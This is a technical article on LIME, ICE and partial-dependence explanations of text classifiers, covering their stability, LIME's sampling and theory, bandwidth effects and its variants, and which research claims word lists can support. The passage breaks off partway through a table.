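# LIME, ICE and partial-dependence explanations of text classifiers: how stable they are and what research claims they can support

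## Text classifiers, local explanations and the claims built on them

A text classifier is a model that takes a document and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" and "not spam" or the names of two political parties. Engineers build classifiers to label documents, but researchers in political science and linguistics often have the labels already. They want to know which words let the classifier tell the groups apart, since those words might show how the groups differ. Most modern classifiers are too complicated to interpret directly, so these researchers use an explanation method, which gives each word a number for its influence on the output.

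Evkoski and Pollak (2023), in *XAI in Computational Linguistics*, trained classifiers to tell left-wing speakers from right-wing ones, using 2,974 speeches on migration that 153 members of the Slovenian parliament gave between 2014 and 2020. Their best classifier was right about 91% of the time, against 51% for a random baseline. Among the most influential words they listed, "refugee" pushed the output towards the left and "illegal migrant" towards the right, and they concluded that the two sides talk about migration differently. Others have used parliamentary speeches similarly. Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues (2023), in *Class Explanations*, explained a classifier of two Swedish parties' speeches, and Sulollari, Karan and Roth (2026), in *Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations*, inferred political shifts from a classifier's mistakes.

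The Slovenian conclusion is plausible, and anyone who follows European politics would have guessed it. How much the list of words adds to that guess depends on the classifier's inputs, how the list is produced, and what kind of claim it has to support.

### From a speech to a prediction

The older kind of classifier works on a bag of words: it receives only which words occur in a document and how often, not their order. "The party left the coalition" and "the coalition left the party" are the same input. Raw counts would let words like "the" swamp everything else, so most researchers reweight them with TF-IDF, which gives a word a high weight when it is frequent in the document and rare in the corpus. The version in scikit-learn's *Feature extraction*, the manual page of a widely used Python library, is

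tf-idf(t, d) = tf(t, d) × [ ln( (1 + n) / (1 + df(t)) ) + 1 ]

where tf(t, d) is the number of times word t occurs in document d, n is the number of documents, and df(t) is the number of documents that contain t. Take a corpus of six documents. A word that occurs once in a document, and in two of the six documents overall, gets 1 × (ln(7/3) + 1) ≈ 1.85. A word that occurs three times in the same document but turns up in all six gets 3 × (ln(7/7) + 1) = 3. The common word's lead has shrunk from three to one to about 1.6 to one.

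The library then rescales each document's weights so that their squares sum to one, which turns 3 and 1.85 into 0.85 and 0.52. This complicates any method that explains by deleting words, because deleting the rare word also raises the common word's weight from 0.85 to 1.

A linear classifier multiplies each word's weight by a learned coefficient and adds up the results, so a researcher can read the coefficients directly. However, the model ignores the context in which a word appears. When Sulollari and colleagues tried a TF-IDF model on Austrian speeches, it assigned social democrats who mentioned "immigration" to right-wing parties even when they spoke in favour of it. Adding short phrases as extra features recovers some word order, and the best Slovenian model did this with phrases of up to three words.

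A fine-tuned transformer is a neural language model, such as BERT, that takes word order into account. Its developers pretrain it on a large body of unlabelled text, and the researcher then trains it further on labelled documents. Küpfer and Meyer (2023), in *BERT and Explainable AI*, compare it to a student who already knows the language and only has to learn biology, whereas a bag-of-words model has to learn both at once. The transformers in the Slovenian study, however, accept at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). More than 60% of the speeches were longer, and Evkoski and Pollak cut off the excess text, so explanations of these models cover only the openings of those speeches.

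Fine-tuning also involves chance. The researcher adds an output layer with random starting weights to the pretrained network and shuffles the training documents. A number called the seed fixes both choices. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, 2020) fine-tuned BERT 2,100 times on four tasks, changing only the seeds. The new layer held about 2,000 of the model's 340 million parameters, yet its starting weights mattered about as much as the order of the data. On the three smaller datasets, some runs failed to learn anything useful.

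Training runs that all succeed can still produce models that disagree about individual documents. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On average, two of the resulting models gave the same label to 98% of test items when classifying movie-review sentiment, but to only 79% when deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. A researcher who trains once is explaining one such model, drawn at random.

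Pretraining also has a random seed, whose effect most researchers never see. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) uses a variance decomposition to attribute 89.9% of the variation in results after fine-tuning, in one grid of runs, to the pretraining seed. Anyone who downloads a single published BERT holds that source of variation fixed without having chosen to. The seed hardly matters for a linear support vector machine (the Slovenian bag-of-words model), because its training problem has a single best solution, but the choice of training documents still matters.

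### LIME, ICE and partial dependence in brief

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. The method makes many copies of one document, deletes random words from each, and records the classifier's output for each copy. It then fits a linear model to those outputs. Each word's weight in that model, called its LIME coefficient, serves as the explanation.

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows the classifier's output for one document as one feature varies and the other features stay fixed. The feature might be the number of times "refugee" occurs in a speech, from zero to five.

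A partial-dependence (PD) curve is the average of the ICE curves over a set of documents. If it rises, more of the word goes with a higher output on average across those documents, though not necessarily in each one.

LIME and ICE are local because they concern one document at a time. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, classes partial dependence as global. Evkoski and Pollak used none of the three. They read the coefficients of their linear model and applied SHAP, a game-theory method that also scores words, to their transformer. The step from scores to conclusions is the same whichever method produces the scores.

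### Three levels of claim

Researchers use explanations of text classifiers to support three kinds of claim. A claim about a prediction concerns one document and one trained classifier, for example that a word pushed the output to the left in a particular speech. A claim about the classifier concerns its behaviour across documents, for example that it generally treats the word as a sign of the left. A claim about language doesn't mention the classifier, for example that left-wing members use the word or think in these terms. The second and third kinds each need the evidence for the one before, plus further evidence.

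Ribeiro and his co-authors distinguished the lower two levels when they separated trusting a prediction from trusting a model. They also warned that an explanation can be right in the neighbourhood of one document and wrong about the classifier overall, because words that matter generally may not matter there, and vice versa. They had less need of the top level because their readers wanted to know whether to rely on a classifier, not to learn about the people who wrote the texts.

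The Slovenian study shows how easily a claim about predictions can become a claim about ideology. For the transformer, Evkoski and Pollak ranked words by the most extreme SHAP value each one reached in any single speech. "Združeni" ("united") came fourth on the left-wing side, with −24.07. This value describes one prediction, and they acknowledge that such a word need not have the same effect in every speech. A few lines later, however, they write that the left "tend to use" words such as "united" and "debate". In the conclusion, they write that left-leaning members use "unity" as a concept, and elsewhere they describe the paper's coefficients as a guide to "a leftist and a rightist ideology's thought and word choice". But "united" also appears in the linear model's list, as part of the name of a party, the United Left. The −24.07 may therefore come from a speaker who was naming a party,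 not talking about unity.

The conclusion may still be true, but the word list alone could not have established it. Somebody has to go back to the speeches and check how the speakers use the word. Evkoski and Pollak recommend their lists as a starting point for qualitative work, which seems sensible to me.

An explanation can also be correct about a classifier without supporting a claim about the people who wrote the texts. Ribeiro and his co-authors explained a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out texts. LIME highlighted the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. LIME was right that the classifier used these words, but they reflect message formatting rather than how atheists write.

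Individual speakers can cause the same problem. If a few members of one side speak very often, the classifier learns their verbal habits as signs of that side. Sulollari and colleagues put all of a member's speeches in either the training data or the test data, so that their classifier could not score well merely by recognising speakers from the training data.

### Three kinds of stability

One way to test a word list is to produce it again and check whether it comes out the same, but papers use "stability" for different versions of this test. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) defines it as the average similarity between repeated runs of one explanation method. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) defines it as the change in the explanation when the input changes slightly and the model and method stay fixed. Knab and colleagues group variation from inputs, sampling,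 repeated runs and the underlying model under one heading, but note that a user who sees an explanation change then cannot tell which of these caused it. Naming each kind of stability after what changes is clearer.

Re-run stability is agreement between explanations of the same document and classifier when only the method's random sampling changes. It matters for claims about individual predictions. If LIME ranks "border" first with one seed and "law" first with another, the claim that "border" drove the prediction depends on the seed. ICE curves are always stable in this sense because they involve no sampling once the document and the range of values are fixed, but this is not evidence that they are correct.

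Subset stability is agreement between explanations of one classifier computed on different sets of documents. It matters for claims about the classifier because researchers can't explain every document it might be used on. For example, a PD curve averaged over 200 speeches from 2015 might rise where a curve for speeches from 2019 is flat. The claim "the classifier treats this word as right-wing" would then hold for the 2015 speeches at most.

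Refit stability is agreement between explanations after the classifier is trained again with another seed or another training sample. If a word drops off the list when the seed changes, its place there was a property of one fitted model and is weak evidence about how speakers use language. *Explaining Classes through Word Attributions* (2021), a study of text registers such as interactive discussion, counted a word as a keyword of its class only if it was selected often enough across 100 training experiments. "Question", "faq" and "forum" met this threshold for interactive discussion. No word met it for spoken texts, a small class that was hard to classify, although a single run would presumably have produced a list for that class too.

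Poor refit stability doesn't undermine a claim about one particular classifier. A company that uses only that model needs to know what that model responds to. But a claim about language needs more than good refit stability. "Posting" would have kept appearing in the explanations however many times the classifier was retrained on the same newsgroup corpus, because the problem was in the corpus.

### Stable and wrong, unstable and right

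Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the classifier responds to. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can easily be plausible but unfaithful, and a researcher who expected "refugee" on the left-wing list would struggle to notice.

Stability does not imply faithfulness. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, point out that a method which gives the same explanation for every input, however wrong, is perfectly stable. Suppose a program answers "refugee, illegal, border, nation, law" for any speech on migration, without using the classifier. Its re-run, subset and refit stability are all perfect, and its answer looks reasonable. One way to detect such a program is to replace the classifier's learned weights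 with random ones. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) repeats a point from earlier work that a method whose output stays the same after this change explains nothing about the model.

An explanation may also change between similar texts because the classifier's behaviour changes. Imagine a sentiment classifier that returns a probability of "positive" of 0.1 for "This is bad", 0.9 for "This is not bad", and 0.5 for either sentence without "bad". Deleting "bad" raises the output by 0.4 in the shorter sentence and lowers it by 0.4 in the longer one. A faithful method therefore has to give "bad" opposite signs in the two sentences, although they differ by only one word. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one word depends on which others are present. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, found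 something close to this in a real model when they applied LIME to a neural network's prediction for "This is not bad." and got positive weights for both "not" and "bad". Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, make the general point that a faithful explanation will look unstable when the model's output changes abruptly.

Stability is worth measuring, but neither stability nor instability settles whether an explanation is correct. Researchers can't measure faithfulness directly because nobody has the classifier's true reasons to compare with an explanation. They use proxies instead, such as whether the output changes when they remove the supposedly important words and stays the same when they remove the others. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different proxies can lead to different conclusions, and calls faithfulness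 an open validation problem.

### Putting a number on agreement

To say that two explanations agree, one needs a measure, and the two common ones can give opposite answers. Suppose two runs of LIME on the same speech return these words, strongest first:

- Run A: refugee, illegal, border, nation, law
- Run B: law, border, refugee, illegal, debate

Top-k overlap is the share of the k strongest words that both lists contain. Here k is 5 and the lists share four words, so the overlap is 0.8, which seems like good agreement.

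Rank correlation compares how the two runs order the words they share. Run A ranks the four shared words, refugee, illegal, border and law, 1 to 4, and run B ranks them 3, 4, 2 and 1. The differences in rank are 2, 2, 1 and 3, and their squares sum to 18. Spearman's formula for m words is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (m(m² − 1)), which gives 1 − 108/60 = −0.8. A paper that says only "the top words were stable" could be describing runs like these, which mostly agree on which words matter but nearly reverse their order.

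Top-k overlap also depends on the length of the text. Two lists of five words drawn at random from a document with ten distinct words will overlap by 0.5 on average, compared with 0.05 for a document with 100 distinct words. An overlap of 0.6 is therefore unimpressive for a tweet but quite strong for a speech. Neither measure registers direction when the lists rank words by the absolute value of their coefficients. "Border" could push the prediction towards the left in one run and towards the right in the other without changing either score.

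## How LIME explains a text, and what has been proved about it

LIME's output is a short list of words with signed numbers. In a tutorial hosted on nbviewer, LIME's developers explain a classifier that gives a newsgroup post a probability of 0.414 of being Christian, and so labels it, correctly, as atheist. The list for this post begins with "Posting" at −0.157. It is tempting to conclude that without "Posting" the probability would have been 0.157 higher, and the developers encourage this. In the project's README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, they take a post with a probability of 0.58, subtract 0.14 and 0.11 for two words, and expect 0.31 once those words are gone. (The subtraction actually gives 0.33.)

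This reading is often wrong. To see why, one has to know where the numbers come from.

### The algorithm and its defaults

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) describes LIME's default procedure. For a document with d distinct words, LIME draws a number s between 1 and d, with each value equally likely. It then picks s of the distinct words at random and deletes every occurrence of them. If "refugee" occurs ten times and LIME picks it, all ten are deleted. LIME repeats this to produce many versions of the document. The package's documentation gives the default number of versions as 5,000, the first of which is the intact original.

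Most of these versions are missing many of the text's words. For a speech with 200 distinct words, about half of the versions are missing 100 or more of them, and only one in twenty is missing ten or fewer.

LIME then gets the classifier's output for each version. This is fast for older models; Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop. With a transformer, each explanation requires 5,000 passes through the network.

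Versions closer to the original count for more. LIME measures closeness with the cosine distance between two lists of zeros and ones that record which words are present. For a version that lacks s of the d words, this distance is 1 − √(1 − s/d), and the weight is

π = exp( −(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²) )

where ν is the bandwidth, which sets how quickly the weight falls as words disappear. The default in the code is 25. The code also multiplies the distance by 100, so this is 0.25 in the formula. With that value, a version without half of its words has a weight of 0.50, a version without three quarters of them has 0.14, and an empty text has 0.0003. "Local" therefore has a loose meaning here, since a text with half its vocabulary missing still counts half as much as the original.

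Next comes the linear model. Let yᵢ be the classifier's output for version i, and let zᵢⱼ be 1 if word j is present in that version and 0 if not. LIME chooses the coefficients β that minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼ zᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²

The current LIME package fits a weighted ridge regression, which is weighted least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. The penalty λ is 1 by default, which has little effect with 5,000 versions of the text and a few dozen words. In the original 2016 method, Ribeiro and colleagues selected the words with the lasso, another kind of penalised regression, and then fitted ordinary least squares. A researcher who cites the 2016 article but runs the current package has therefore used a different fitting procedure from the one cited.

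LIME reports ten words by default. For lists of more than six words, it keeps the words with the largest absolute coefficients. For shorter lists, it adds words one at a time. Asking for the top five can therefore return words that are not the first five of the top ten.

### What deletion means for a transformer

By default, LIME deletes words from a text and closes the gaps. A bag-of-words model can handle the missing words, but a transformer also responds to word order. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give the example of "The movie was bad" becoming "movie bad". A classifier trained on ordinary prose may respond arbitrarily to such fragments, and LIME will attribute those responses to the words.

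Closing the gaps left by deleted words also shifts the remaining words. *TextExplainer*, a manual page for ELI5, a second implementation of LIME, describes a classifier that checks for a particular word in third position. Deleting the second word changes the output, even though that word is irrelevant. A related problem affects long documents if the classifier ignores everything after 512 tokens. Deleting words near the start brings later passages within the limit, so the explanation reflects text that played no part in the original prediction. Researchers can prevent this by cutting the document to the limit before passing it to LIME.

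The package has a setting for classifiers that use word order, which replaces each hidden word with the string "UNKWORDZ" and keeps the positions. Every occurrence of a word then gets its own coefficient, so "refugee" may matter in the first sentence and not in the last. But no natural text contains "UNKWORDZ", and a transformer will probably split it into several meaningless pieces. Another option is to fill each gap with a language model's prediction, as some users of ICE curves do. DIANNA's *lime_text*, a wrapper around LIME, masks by position unless the user changes the setting. The ferret toolkit, which wraps LIME for transformers, also masks words by default. "LIME with default settings" may therefore refer to quite different changes to the text in different papers.

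A language model that answers a prompt needs more preparation, because LIME requires a function that takes a list of texts and returns a probability for each label, whereas a model asked "Is this speaker left-wing or right-wing?" returns words. If the researcher can see the probabilities of the possible next tokens, they can rescale those of the two labels to sum to one. Otherwise they can ask the question several times for each version of the text and use the share of each answer, but ten answers for each of 5,000 versions means 50,000 queries to explain one speech. Ribeiro and colleagues also allow a plain 0 or 1 as the output. This takes fewer queries, but when the model is confident, nearly every version gets the same label and most coefficients end up near zero.

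### "Not good film"

A three-word review can show what a LIME coefficient measures. Suppose a classifier gives "not good film" a 0.2 probability of being positive. It ignores "film" and responds to the other two words as shown in the table. Each row covers two versions of the text, one with "film" and one without, which makes eight in total. LIME's sampling treats these versions unequally, but assume for now that all eight have the same weight.

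| Words present | Classifier's output | Linear model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| neither "not" nor "good" | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| "good" only | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| "not" only | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| "not" and "good" | 0.2 | 0.35 |

With equal weights, a word's coefficient is the average output of the versions that contain it minus the average output of those that don't. For "good" this is 0.55 − 0.45 = +0.1. For "not" it is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and for "film" it is 0.

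In LIME's explanation, then, "good" pushes this review towards "positive". But deleting "good" from the actual text raises the probability of "positive" from 0.2 to 0.4. A user who followed the README would have expected it to fall to 0.1.

Both numbers are correct. "Good" raises the output by 0.4 when "not" is absent and lowers it by 0.2 when "not" is present, and the coefficient is the average of the two. But this review contains "not", so the effect of "good" here is −0.2. No set of three coefficients could capture both effects, but a model with an extra term for the pair would fit all eight versions exactly, with +0.4 for "good", −0.1 for "not" and −0.6 for having both.

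Along with the coefficients, the LIME package returns two figures that can show when the linear model fits poorly. These are the linear model's prediction for the original text and its R², the share of variation in the classifier's outputs that the linear model reproduces. In this example, the linear model predicts 0.35 when the classifier's output is 0.2, and R² is about 0.65. Published studies that use LIME would be easier to judge if they reported both figures.

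A poor fit is a stronger reason to distrust an explanation than a good fit is to trust it. ELI5's developers show this with several deliberately chosen classifiers. Their version of LIME fits a logistic regression to single words and two-word phrases, then checks how often it picks the same label as the classifier on fresh distorted texts, giving more weight to texts closer to the original. For a reasonable classifier of medical newsgroup posts, the agreement was 99%. For an artificial classifier that responded to the word "medication" and to whether the text had an odd number of characters, it fell to 79%, which revealed the failure. But a classifier that used fragments of four or five characters instead of words still reached 92%, with a sensible-looking explanation that misdescribed how it worked. Agreement can also be high because every distorted text is easy to classify, in which case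 almost any linear model will agree with the classifier.

### What the theory guarantees

Mardaoui and Garreau studied what LIME returns for classifiers simple enough that the right answer is known. They first proved that, as the number of versions grows, the coefficients converge to a fixed vector that depends only on the classifier, the document and LIME's settings, so two runs that disagree are noisy estimates of the same vector.

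For a long document and a wide bandwidth, the target has a simple form. Write E[f | j] for the classifier's average output over random versions that keep word j. Then

βⱼ ≈ 3 × ( E[f | j] − the average of E[f | k] over all words k )

LIME gives a word a high coefficient if the classifier's output is higher when that word is kept than when a typical word is kept. Every term in the formula is an average over versions of the text with words removed. The original document is only one of thousands of versions, so the coefficient of "good" may not match the effect of "good" in the original review.

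The target is also linear in the classifier, so if a classifier's output is the sum of two others' outputs, its explanation is the sum of their explanations. A random forest's explanation is therefore the average of its trees' explanations, apart from sampling noise. Likewise, if someone retrains a transformer five times and averages the five probabilities, LIME's explanation of the average is the average of the five explanations, which hides any disagreement between them.

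**Decision trees.** One of Mardaoui and Garreau's test classifiers returns 1 if a restaurant review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything", and 0 otherwise. They proved that LIME gives large coefficients to the words such rules use and small ones to the rest. In a long review that contains all three words, their formulas give about 0.7 for "food" and 0.2 for each of the others when the bandwidth is wide. This is reassuring, but the coefficients don't measure the effect of deleting a word. Removing "food" alone changes nothing because "about" and "everything" still trigger the rule, and removing either of those alone changes nothing because "food" is still there. A method that deleted one word at a time would therefore give all three a score of zero. LIME's averaging finds the words that this simpler method misses, although it gave the wrong sign in "not good film".

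**Models linear in TF-IDF.** For a linear classifier on TF-IDF values, the coefficient is approximately

βⱼ ≈ 1.36 × (the model's weight for word j) × (the TF-IDF value of word j in the document)

The factor of 1.36 comes from the rescaling of TF-IDF values described earlier, which raises the values of the remaining words whenever LIME deletes others. Among versions that keep word j, LIME has deleted on average about a third of the other words, which multiplies the remaining values by 1/√(1 − 1/3) ≈ 1.22. Among versions that keep two given words, the average is a quarter, and the multiplier is 1/√(1 − 1/4) ≈ 1.15. Mardaoui and Garreau's formula combines these as 3 × 1.22 − 2 × 1.15 = 1.36. Since this factor is the same for every word, LIME's ranking is identical to ranking words by weight times TF-IDF.

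The result assumes a wide bandwidth, a long document and no single word that dominates the document. It also applies to the model's raw sum, whereas most people give LIME a probability, which logistic regression computes by passing that sum through an S-shaped function. For probabilities, the rule is at best an approximation, and a poor one when the classifier is nearly certain.

### Where the guarantees run out

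The convergence theorem includes a number of versions that is sufficient for a given accuracy. Up to constants, and for a classifier that returns probabilities, the number is

n ≥ d⁹ × e^(10/ν²) × log(8d/η) / ε²

where ε is the permitted error and η the permitted chance of exceeding it. At the default bandwidth, 10/ν² is 160 and e¹⁶⁰ is about 3 × 10⁶⁹. For a review with 30 distinct words, d⁹ adds a factor of 2 × 10¹³. The guarantee would thus need more than 10⁸² versions, and LIME uses 5,000.

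Even so, 5,000 versions may be enough. Mardaoui and Garreau suspect that their bound is much too pessimistic for long documents, and their simulations support this. They ran LIME 100 times with default settings on Yelp reviews with 29 and 35 distinct words, using a small tree and a linear model, and the coefficients clustered closely around the predicted values. The results were no worse for a review with 52 distinct words. With only 50 versions, the coefficients varied greatly. The case for 5,000 versions therefore rests on experiments with simple classifiers and short texts. The simulations did not cover texts as long as a parliamentary speech, which may have 500 distinct words and so only ten versions per coefficient. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) classes the whole analysis as work on fidelity, not stability, and how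 much real explanations vary between runs has to be measured.

For tables of numbers, LIME provably gives a coefficient of zero to any feature the model ignores. Mardaoui and Garreau could not prove this for text, and "not good film" shows why. With LIME's actual sampling and default bandwidth instead of equal weights, their formulas give about −0.45 for "not", +0.05 for "good" and twice that, +0.10, for "film", which the classifier ignores.

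This happens because LIME always deletes at least one word, so the intact text appears only once among the 5,000 versions. Almost every version that contains both "not" and "good", and so scores 0.2, lacks "film". The regression therefore gives "film" a positive coefficient. The effect shrinks quickly as documents get longer, and in the simulated reviews the irrelevant words had coefficients near zero. It could still matter for headlines, search queries and very short tweets.

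### The bandwidth can change a word's sign

Users of LIME rarely change the bandwidth, but its value can affect whether a word appears as evidence for or against a label. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. Mardaoui and Garreau knew of no principled way to choose the bandwidth and found the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

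The made-up classifier helps to explain the flip. Put "not" and "good" into a long review, and let the classifier respond to them as before and ignore everything else. Working through the formulas gives these coefficients for "good":

| Bandwidth in the theory | Setting in the code | Coefficient of "good" |
|---|---|---|
| unlimited | unlimited | +0.10 |
| 0.25 (default) | 25 | +0.02 |
| 0.10 | 10 | −0.08 |
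| close to zero | close to zero | close to −0.20 |

With a wide bandwidth, LIME gives as much weight to versions without "not" as to those with it. As the bandwidth narrows, only versions with few words removed count. Most of those still contain "not", so the coefficient for "good" approaches −0.2, the word's contribution to the actual text. The default bandwidth is close to the value at which the sign changes, so a researcher's finding that "good" counted in favour of this review would depend on the default the package's developers chose.

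With a narrow bandwidth, fewer versions carry any real weight, so the results are noisier, as Mardaoui and Garreau saw when they tried 0.05, and the ridge penalty is no longer negligible. Anyone who only wants the effect of removing each word from the actual text can delete the words one at a time, which takes d queries and no sampling, but this would miss "food" in the restaurant example. The sensible course is to repeat the analysis at two or three bandwidths and drop any word whose sign changes.

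### Later theory: one layer of attention

Mardaoui and Garreau's paper has no comparable result for transformers. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) makes partial progress toward one by studying a classifier with a single layer of attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token contributes to a transformer's output. In this study, LIME replaces a word with a placeholder token instead of removing it.

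They showed that a word's coefficient is roughly proportional to the difference between what the word contributes to the output and what the placeholder would contribute in the same position. A word's contribution is the attention it receives multiplied by the content it passes on. This difference is sensible to report because it takes account of the later part of the network. A word that receives much attention but has no effect on the final score gets a coefficient near zero, whereas a chart of attention weights would highlight it.

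The formula also shows that the explanation depends on the choice of placeholder. If the classifier scores the placeholder as slightly negative, every word will seem slightly more positive than it is. Lopardo and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the placeholder carefully.

The proof by Lopardo and colleagues assumes a long document with no repeated words, a single token per word and a wide bandwidth, although the formula matched LIME's default output well on real reviews that did contain repetitions. A larger limitation is that the proof covers only a single layer, while the standard BERT model has twelve, with further non-linear steps between them. Lopardo and colleagues warn that the errors of their approximation could build up from layer to layer. Their result therefore gives some theoretical support for applying LIME to a fine-tuned BERT, but no theorem covers that case.

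### The main variants

Knab and colleagues classify LIME's many variants by the step they change and the problem they address, and warn that fixing one problem can worsen another. Most of the variants that matter for text are designed to make either the coefficients less noisy or the altered texts more natural.

Mihaila and colleagues list several methods of the first kind. DLIME replaces random sampling with a fixed neighbourhood, S-LIME uses hypothesis tests to stabilise the result, BayLIME fits a Bayesian linear model, and OptiLIME revises the weighting. *Green LIME* (2025) borrows from the statistical design of experiments, the study of how to choose informative cases to test instead of drawing them at random.

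*GLIME* (2023) points out that LIME can spend much of its computation on versions with tiny weights. One form of the method builds the weights into the sampling by drawing nearby versions more often, then counts all the sampled versions equally. It converges to the same coefficients as LIME, but faster. The published analysis covers images divided into patches. Text has less to gain because, at the default bandwidth, the average weight of a text version is already about 0.5.

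All of these can improve re-run stability, but none of them fixes the problem with "not good film". With its default settings, LIME approaches a misleading coefficient for that phrase as the number of versions grows, so a method that reaches the same coefficient with fewer versions is still misleading.

*Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) proposes FRED, which does not use a linear model. FRED alters each word with a probability of one half and scores a word by how far the average output falls when the word is missing. This score is easier to understand than a regression coefficient. FRED also looks for the smallest set of words whose joint removal lowers the average by a chosen amount. With simple masking, however, all eight versions of "not good film" are equally likely, and "good" gets a score of +0.05, which has the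 same sign as in LIME. FRED can instead replace words with others of the same part of speech and the opposite sentiment, which could give a different result.

Methods that delete whole phrases, such as PR-LIME, which Mihaila and colleagues mention, come closer to a solution. If such a method treated "not good" as a unit, it would compare the classifier's output with the phrase (0.2) to its output without it (0.5) and report −0.3. These methods need the right phrases to be identified first, usually by a grammatical parser.

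The newest variants use a large language model to produce fluent texts. In LLiMe, the model paraphrases the document. Mihaila and colleagues object that a paraphrase changes vocabulary, syntax and tone together, so nobody can tell which change affected the classifier's output. In their own method, LIME-LLM, a language model leaves some words unchanged and fills in the others. It produces only 20 versions of each text, half meant to preserve the classifier's label and half meant to change it. A weighted linear model then gives the coefficients, as usual.

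They tested LIME-LLM on 150 sentences that BERT classifiers had labelled correctly. They scored each method by how well its coefficients picked out the words that human annotators had marked as important, on a scale where random coefficients get 0.5 and perfect agreement gets 1. LIME-LLM scored 0.681 on movie reviews, 34% higher than LIME, and 0.598 on sentences with grammatical errors, 135% higher than LIME.

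These results are weaker evidence than they look, because agreement with annotators measures how plausible an explanation is to people rather than how faithful it is to the classifier. The method also deliberately hides strong sentiment words when it tries to change the label, so the language model's instructions already include an assumption about which words matter.

The comparison with LIME is also doubtful. If 0.598 is a 135% improvement, LIME scored about 0.25, well below chance, which suggests a problem with the set-up. One possible cause is the bandwidth. Mihaila and colleagues give LIME's default as 0.75, but the default for text is 25. If they ran the text version with 0.75, a ten-word sentence with one word missing would have had a weight of less than one ten-billionth, leaving LIME almost nothing to fit.

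## How ICE and partial-dependence plots are drawn for text

ICE and PD curves show how a model's output changes as a single feature varies, whereas LIME deletes many words at once. Jerome Friedman introduced PD curves in 2001. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2014) added ICE curves because a PD curve averages over examples and can hide differences between them.

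ICE and partial-dependence plots were designed for tabular data, where each feature is a column whose values a program can overwrite. To use them on text, a researcher first has to define the features, and most of the difficulties below come from that step.

### One curve per document

Let v be the value of the feature under study, and let rᵢ stand for everything else about document i. If f is the classifier's output, the ICE curve of document i is

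ICEᵢ(v) = f(v, rᵢ)

and the PD curve over n documents is

PD(v) = (1/n) × Σᵢ f(v, rᵢ)

To draw a PD curve for "refugee" over 200 speeches, a researcher sets the word's count to zero in every speech and averages the classifier's 200 outputs. The researcher then repeats this for a count of one, two and so on, so a curve with six counts takes 1,200 queries.

The average is misleading when the feature has different effects in different documents. Goldstein and colleagues simulated an outcome that rises with one variable in about half the cases and falls just as steeply in the other half, depending on the sign of a second variable. They fitted boosted trees to 1,000 such cases. The PD curve was nearly flat, as if the variable didn't matter, while the ICE curves formed an X.

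They found the same pattern in a clinical trial of 156 patients who had received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine. The treatment feature had only two values, like a word that is present or absent. The PD curve was flat, but switching the treatment moved individual patients' predicted depression scores by up to three points in either direction. The model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried ones.

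ICE curves can be hard to compare because they start at different heights. One speech may have a probability of 0.1 before any change and another 0.8. The centred version subtracts each curve's value at a reference point v*:

centred ICEᵢ(v) = f(v, rᵢ) − f(v*, rᵢ)

Goldstein and colleagues recommend the feature's lowest or highest value as the reference. For a word count, zero is the natural choice, and each curve then shows how adding the word to that document changes the prediction. The derivative version plots the slope of each curve, which for a whole-number count is f(v + 1, rᵢ) − f(v, rᵢ). If the feature has no interactions, all the derivative curves coincide. Their standard deviation at each value of v shows where they differ.

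*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) gives the usual rule that parallel lines in an ICE plot indicate no major interactions, while diverging or crossing lines indicate some. It also warns that a plot with too many lines becomes unreadable. For a word that is either present or absent, a histogram of the differences between the classifier's outputs with and without the word shows the same information as the centred plot, with less clutter.

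ICE curves plotted as probabilities may not be parallel even when the model contains no interaction between words on its own scale. Logistic regression, for example, adds up word contributions in log-odds and then converts the sum to a probability between 0 and 1. A word that adds 1 to the log-odds raises one document's probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but another's only from 0.95 to 0.98. Goldstein and colleagues plotted a diabetes classifier in log-odds, and the same choice makes sense for text classifiers, many of which return probabilities very close to 0 or 1. Curves that run in opposite directions still indicate an interaction, because the conversion preserves order and can't turn a rise into a fall.

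### Same classifier, different documents

The "not good film" classifier has curves of this kind, since adding "good" raises the output from 0.5 to 0.9 without "not" and lowers it from 0.4 to 0.2 with it. If a share p of the documents contains "not", the PD curve's step from "good" absent to "good" present is

0.4 × (1 − p) − 0.2 × p = 0.4 − 0.6p

| Share of documents with "not" | PD, "good" absent | PD, "good" present | Step |
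|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.76 | +0.28 |
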